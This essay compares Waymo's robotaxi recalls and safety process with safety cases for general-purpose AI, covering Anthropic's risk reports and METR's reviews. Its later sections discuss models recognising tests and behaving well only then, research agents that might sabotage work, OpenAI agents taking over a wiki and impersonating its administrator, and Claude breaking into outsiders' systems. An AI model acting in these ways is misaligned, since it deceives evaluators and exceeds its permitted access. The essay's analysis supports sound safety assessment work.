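For the November recalls, The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871 vehicles. That is the June figure, probably copied from the earlier recall. Rivers gives 4,488, as does Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. Rivers also says the police-direction recall appears to cover the same fleet.

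These figures are the number of vehicles recalled, not the number of incidents. A recall can cover thousands of cars because they all run the faulty software, even if only a few have encountered the situation that triggers the fault.

### When the car sees the hazard and drives on

Missed detections don't fully explain these failures. The school bus recall describes cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then moved. The freeway filing leaves open the possibility that cars gave a construction zone too little weight. In a third recall, over flooded roads, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars on faster roads that detected a lane that might be impassable and slowed down but didn't stop.

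That recall came after an empty robotaxi encountered a flooded road on 20 April 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) reports that Waymo placed extra constraints on its operations while it developed a permanent fix. Like the freeway restrictions, these constraints kept cars away from conditions they handled badly.

Testing only whether the model detects school buses, cones and floodwater would have missed much of this. The developer also has to test what the car does when two goals conflict, such as staying stopped for a bus and keeping out of its way. This takes many more tests, because 20 driving goals make 190 pairs, and a change to how the ADS predicts other people's behaviour could affect any of them. The work would be manageable if the developer started with the pairs where a conflict could injure someone.

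The onboard validation layer is supposed to stop paths that break traffic laws, but in November cars still entered closed lanes. None of the recall reports mentions the layer. It may not have had a rule for these closures, or it may have received the same wrong information as the Driver. It may also have rejected other paths, which outsiders would not see.

Waymo could run the teacher and the student on the recorded scenes to check whether distillation contributed. If the teacher stayed out of the closed lane and the student entered it, distillation would be one possible cause. If both entered, Waymo should look first at the teacher, the training data or the goals that both models learned. If both stayed out, the fault may lie in other software or in the way the car used its information.

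### Is the safety case working?

Waymo can argue that these recalls show its safety process works. No safety case can anticipate every situation, so field monitoring is one of the twelve release criteria. Waymo detected the first school bus event through its monitoring, and its engineers identified a specific cause within weeks. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. Because Waymo owns its cars, it can update the whole fleet in days, whereas carmakers have to reach thousands of private owners. The Machine Record reports that Waymo describes the November recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety.

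This defends having a monitoring system better than it defends the approvals. When Waymo approves a fix, it predicts how the updated cars will behave. It deployed the school bus fix "following successful validation", but cars passed school buses again afterwards. It resumed freeway driving after the June update, but cars again entered closed lanes. In the earlier hypothetical of 30 approved releases, the upper limit on the share of bad approvals was about 10% if none were found to be bad. If three were bad, the limit would be about 24%.

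How much these failures count against the approval method depends on why the later incidents happened. If the school bus update removed one cause and the remaining incidents came from wrong answers by remote agents, the engineers fixed the right fault but defined the problem too narrowly. If cars continued to misjudge whether they were blocking buses, the validation failed. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes, so it should help settle this.

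The freeway record is harder to defend. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes after the June update much as they had before it, and the company's public response was slower in the autumn than in May. Waymo announced no halt after eight entries between 1 October and 6 November, and three more cars drove into closed lanes on 9 November. It stopped freeway driving nationwide only after California had acted. Waymo may have been investigating the earlier entries, but a monitoring system has to limit exposure to the hazard while engineers look for a cause.

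The entries were also clustered in time, with 15 of the 24 listed in the two recalls happening on three days. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the same kind of closure misled several cars. Human drivers sometimes make the same mistakes as each other too, but cars with the same release all run the same software. Once one car has entered a closure, the developer should assume that others may too, and route the fleet around it until someone has checked.

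A limit set in advance would have made the response depend less on judgement. Before resuming in June, Waymo could have committed to stop freeway driving after, say, two entries in a month. Waymo may have had such limits internally, but the public record doesn't show what they were or whether the autumn entries exceeded them.

### How a safe record and an imminent hazard can both be true

Waymo's crash comparison shows 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. California's DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed an "imminent hazard". The two findings are compatible, partly because they cover different driving. The human benchmark excludes freeways, while the DMV's finding concerns freeways, particularly construction zones with people working in them.

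Even on the same roads, an average crash rate can stay low when a small amount of the driving is very dangerous. If each of the 11 autumn entries had a 1% chance of seriously injuring a worker (an invented figure), the expected number of serious injuries would be 0.11, and there would be a 90% chance that no worker was seriously injured. Over the same 40 days, Waymo's fleet would have driven about 23 million miles. At its usual rate, it would have had about 0.25 serious crashes, compared with about five for human drivers over the same distance. Adding 0.11 would still leave Waymo's rate 93% lower than the human rate.

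The DMV has to consider whether someone could be seriously injured while it investigates. At the autumn rate, cars would enter closed lanes about 50 more times in six months. If each entry carried the same 1% risk of serious injury, the chance of at least one such injury would be about 40%.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events, but 11 entries are too few to show that they are safe. Even if the entries were independent, 11 without a collision would be consistent with a collision risk of up to 24% per entry. That risk matters more to the workers behind the cones than Waymo's average over 271 million miles.

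## What this suggests for assuring general-purpose AI

The California DMV could name the hazard on the freeway, count the entries and order Waymo's cars off that kind of road. Regulating general-purpose AI this way is much harder because the same language model may write software, answer medical questions and act as an agent that operates a computer by itself, and its developer can't list every use in advance. Researchers have still borrowed the safety case from older industries, and one laboratory, Anthropic, now publishes arguments that closely resemble safety cases.

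### From nuclear plants to language models

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set safety goals and left each operator to show how it met them. This approach suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write rules for it. But Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopted safety cases because the method seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

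Two papers from 2024 extended the method to the most capable general-purpose models. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, sets out four ways to argue that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't capable of causing one, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, explains how companies and governments could use such arguments.

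A robotaxi company can't argue that its cars are incapable of serious harm, because any car can kill someone. Safety arguments for language models have so far relied mostly on this kind of claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made this argument when it first planned its work on safety cases. It wrote that existing models weren't capable enough to pose some severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. AISI began sketching safety cases for stronger models because that argument would eventually stop working.

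One of those sketches, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The company trains the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in each other's answers. The safety case depends on the claims that winning debates makes the agent honest, that the agent stays honest after deployment, and that its work can tolerate a few errors. The last claim limits where the company can use the agent, much as an ODD limits where a car can drive.

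Habli and colleagues think most of this work starts too far from actual use. Their BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) links four smaller arguments, covering ethics, the whole system, models built for one purpose, and general-purpose models. Waymo's car would need at least the last three, because the car and its remote agents form the system, the Driver has a single purpose, and the VLM trained "using Gemini" has a general-purpose model behind it. Habli and colleagues also point out that a model that can explain how to make a pathogen does no harm by itself. Someone has to want to use the answer and have the means, so the safety case has to cover those conditions too.

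*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies methods from safety-critical industries to earlier sketches of AI safety cases. Its case study covers weapons-related capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other goals.

### Has any laboratory published a safety case?

Anthropic has come closest. Its first attempt, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published an internal review and an outside review with the report.

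Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further. Its section on misalignment, meaning a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, rests on eight numbered claims. Two of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that Anthropic has considered enough threats. The section also lists ways the argument could fail, which serve as defeaters.

The report is a structured argument with evidence, so it meets that part of the definition of a safety case. It is weaker on showing that a system is "acceptably safe for a stated use", because it covers several models at once and concentrates on catastrophic risks from misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It doesn't argue that Claude is safe for a particular use, such as advising patients. A comparable document for Waymo might cover someone hijacking the whole fleet and leave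 out ordinary crashes. Anthropic has published safety cases for particular catastrophic risks, but not for a product.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, along with the weaknesses of each. A safety case could include these kinds of evidence, but a developer would still have to connect them to a claim about a specific model in a specific use.

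### Which driving practices carry over

Each of the main driving practices depends on a condition that general-purpose AI may not meet:

| Practice | Condition that makes it work for cars | Does general-purpose AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded ODD | The developer can define the permitted conditions and keep the car within them | Only in narrow products |
| Human benchmark | Human drivers have a measured crash rate | For some tasks, but not for catastrophes |
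| Staged rollout | Harm grows with use, and the company can withdraw the cars | Partly, if the developer hosts the model |
| Scenario coverage | Roads and traffic limit what can happen | Only in narrow products |
| Incident reporting | Crashes leave evidence, and companies must report them | Partly |
| Approval of each release | One version does one job, and a board can reject it before use | Partly |
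| Independent review | An outsider can demand evidence and stop the service | Rarely |

**Bounded ODD.** A company can build a chatbot that only answers questions about train times, and test it for that. Users of a general-purpose model bring their own tasks, and some disguise what they want, as when a person planning an attack pretends to be a chemistry student. This makes a list of permitted uses much harder to enforce than a restriction on driving in fog.

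Laboratories can still state conditions for their arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers, suggested that Anthropic make its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 conditional on no other major AI developer using Claude at scale. Such a developer might have weaker safeguards. If one started using Claude at scale, Anthropic would have to redo part of the argument.

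**Human benchmark.** A hospital could compare a model's errors in discharge letters with those of its doctors. There is no comparable human rate for an AI agent sabotaging safety research, or for helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A record without catastrophes can't replace that benchmark, because the arithmetic that limits what crash-free miles can show also applies here. If catastrophes happened at a constant rate, a year without one would only rule out an average of more than three a year, and six weeks without one would only rule out more than 26 a year.

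METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Such a record can reasonably support other evidence, especially about what the model can do, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

A developer that hosts its model can roll it out in stages, starting with a few users, watching for problems and switching it off if needed. This works for common faults that do limited damage. It doesn't work if a single use can cause a catastrophe, or if the developer has published the weights, because the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

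A language model, unlike a robotaxi parked in a depot, can also be dangerous before its public release, because the laboratory may already be using it to write code and train the next model. The risks in Anthropic's sabotage reports include backdoors in code and poisoned training data for future models. Because internal use carries such risks, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A laboratory therefore has to treat internal use as the first stage of a rollout.

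**Scenario coverage.** Catalogues of driving conflicts work because vehicles' paths can meet in only a limited number of ways. The Opus 4.6 report similarly lists eight ways sabotage could lead to a catastrophe. METR agreed that low risk in all eight would indicate low sabotage risk overall, but the list gives little indication of how many of the situations in each category Anthropic has tested.

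Misuse also makes the Good-Turing estimate of what testing has missed unreliable. The estimate is valid only if the next situation comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, but an attacker looks for requests that nobody has tested. Even if only 0.4% of ordinary requests are of an unseen type, almost all of an attacker's requests could be.

Incident reporting transfers better than most practices because it doesn't require the developer to predict how people will use the model. It does require someone to notice the incident and report it, which can be harder with a model than with a car crash because the only evidence may be logs that the company owns, rather than a damaged car.

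*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks. Some posed as the site's administrator with a nearly identical username. OpenAI apparently knew for months before the incident became public. Anthropic disclosed a failure of its own in its August report. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) says the bioweapon filters on contractor chats were off for 11 months. Outsiders would have had little chance of finding out without that disclosure.

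California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but companies and critics can still disagree about what an incident means. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about cases in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. Anthropic told Congress that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later backed away from that explanation. California's new rule on reporting test drivers' takeovers leaves similar room for disagreement.

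Waymo's Safety Board can reject a release because each one has a definite version and job, and targets that the board approved beforehand. Laboratories can also review each model, but public release is a poor time for the only review if the company already uses the model internally. For misalignment, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than assessments of one model at its public deployment. A laboratory probably needs both, since a yearly review could miss a bad model released a month later.

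The review also needs the power to block a system. Calvin objects to a new version of Anthropic's safety policy, which he says abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't provide enough assurance, regardless of what competitors do. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. That may be right for a company with reckless competitors, but it means a failed safety case wouldn't necessarily block a model. Waymo's board also decides in private, but the releases it rejects don't go on the road.

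### Models that recognise a test

The car industry is familiar with machines that behave differently in tests. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Engineers had written that behaviour into the software, where investigators could look for it, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

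Needham and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 data sets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real case 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92. Models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests in ordinary chats, which is unfortunate because agents can do more damage.

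Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one. But if it does, the usual statistics become much weaker. Suppose a model does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of real cases, recognises a share *r* of tests, and always behaves well in those. The failure rate in testing is then:

Observed rate = *p*(1 − *r*)

If a developer sees no failures in 3,000 tests, the rule of three limits the observed rate to 0.1%. If the model recognises no tests, *p* has the same limit. If it recognises 90% of them, *p* could be as high as 1%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on *p*. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, because the developer also has to know *r*.

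This problem also makes improvement hard to interpret. If a new model fails fewer tests than the old one, it may behave better, or it may be better at recognizing when it is being tested.

METR criticised Anthropic for relying on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether Opus 4.6 recognised them as artificial. Anthropic had pointed in its report to its heavy use of scenarios newly generated for each run, but METR expected models to recognise those as artificial too. In its August report, Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The equivalent for a car would be a Driver that yielded to pedestrians only on the test track.

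### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic's August report is the closest that general-purpose AI has come to outside review of a safety case. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Safeguards and alignment training persuaded them less. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

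The reason they agree matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the model's capabilities are limited, the conclusion could stop holding when the next model arrives, even if Anthropic changes nothing else. Waymo's safety case can't rely on limited capability, because its cars can always cause harm, so it has to rely on how well they drive.

An earlier METR review reached a similar result. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Opus 4.6 had passed most of the relevant tests, so they could no longer establish its limits. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if all 16 had agreed, up to about 17% of staff could have held the opposite view. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".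 METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone, but it agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model wasn't capable enough to automate research.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the August version. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In all of these reviews, METR accepted the conclusion but criticized the argument for it. Recording only METR's agreement would have left out these criticisms, which were the more useful part of the reviews.

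The October misalignment review was "relatively lightweight" and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusions in response to its comments. Still, the veto limited the review's independence, because Anthropic could have blocked a bad review, a power Waymo doesn't have over the DMV.

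Anthropic has since given METR more access. 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news article, reported that from 15 October 2026 six METR staff could use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. But more access didn't mean that the public saw more evidence. METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see what kind of evidence is missing.

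Amodei has compared embedded evaluators like METR to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and concludes that METR isn't a meaningful check at all. METR has about 35 employees, accepts free use of AI labs' models, and has social ties to the labs' staff. It also can't force Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

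That is too strong, because METR published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid. But Gyges is right about authority, since METR can only tell the public that it isn't convinced, while the DMV can keep Waymo off California's freeways until the company shows that its fix works. Anthropic also had Claude review the August assessment, but this is a much weaker check because related models can share errors.

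### When one language model teaches another

Developers also distil large language models into smaller ones, and some disclose more than others about the larger models, or teachers. Meta's *Llama 3.2* model card (2024) names two larger Llama models whose output probabilities helped train the versions with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek produced with the help of its large model. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says the smaller models learned from a sample of the teacher's probabilities for each word, but doesn't name the teacher.

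Meta also used a teacher model's safety results for its students. It had tested the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 to find out whether they helped people plan attacks with chemical or biological weapons. In the Llama 3.2 card, Meta states that these tests also cover the two small Llama 3.2 models, because the small models are less capable. The 70-billion-parameter model was one of their teachers.

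If a teacher model can't help someone make a weapon, that is fairly good evidence that a much smaller student can't either, although students sometimes beat their teachers at particular tasks. The same argument doesn't work for good behaviour. A teacher may be able to explain how to make a nerve agent but reliably refuse to do so. If the training examples contain chemistry but few refusals, the student could learn some of the chemistry without learning to refuse.

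Little public evidence exists on how often this happens in the most capable commercial models, because developers rarely publish a teacher's safety results beside its student's. The nearest parallel is Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, in training and capabilities that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR, which saw private information about the changes, concluded that Opus 4.5's behaviour couldn't provide strong assurance about Opus 4.6. A distilled student with a tenth of its teacher's parameters would need at least as much new evidence as Opus 4.6.

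The comparisons proposed earlier for driving models would work here with small changes. The developer would give the teacher and the student the same dangerous requests, in both obvious and disguised forms, and compare refusals for each kind of harm. It would also look for unwanted behaviors they share. Removing harmful examples from the training data isn't enough, because the student can pick up a trait from the teacher's unrelated answers through subliminal learning.

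### Is driving a good model to follow?

Habli and colleagues think one kind of argument can cover both cars and general-purpose AI. A safety case for either has to state where people will use the system, what could go wrong and who bears the risk. On this view, AI laboratories are wrong to study a model's capabilities without the system around it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* likewise treats experience from safety-critical industries as the foundation that AI safety cases have lacked.

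No one argues the opposing view as directly, but METR and Gyges each reject part of the comparison. METR objects to making one model's public release the main point of assessment, which is how Waymo's approval process works. Gyges objects to treating voluntary access as regulation. Neither is writing about cars, and both would probably welcome some of the DMV's powers.

The York view is more convincing for products with a narrow use. For example, most of what Waymo does would also work for a hospital that uses a language model only to draft discharge letters, with a doctor signing each one. The hospital could define the permitted letters, compare the model's error rate with that of its doctors, start on one ward, and sample unusual cases. If the developer replaced the model, the hospital could repeat the tests before switching.

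No number of good discharge letters would show that the underlying model is safe for everyone else. The same model might help a stranger plan an attack or sabotage research inside the company that made it. The developer needs a separate safety case for those risks, with evidence that doesn't depend on an average over ordinary use. Safety cases for driving offer the least help here. A developer that cited a billion harmless conversations to rule out these risks would be making the same mistake as a robotaxi company that cited its crash rate on city streets when asked about freeway construction zones.
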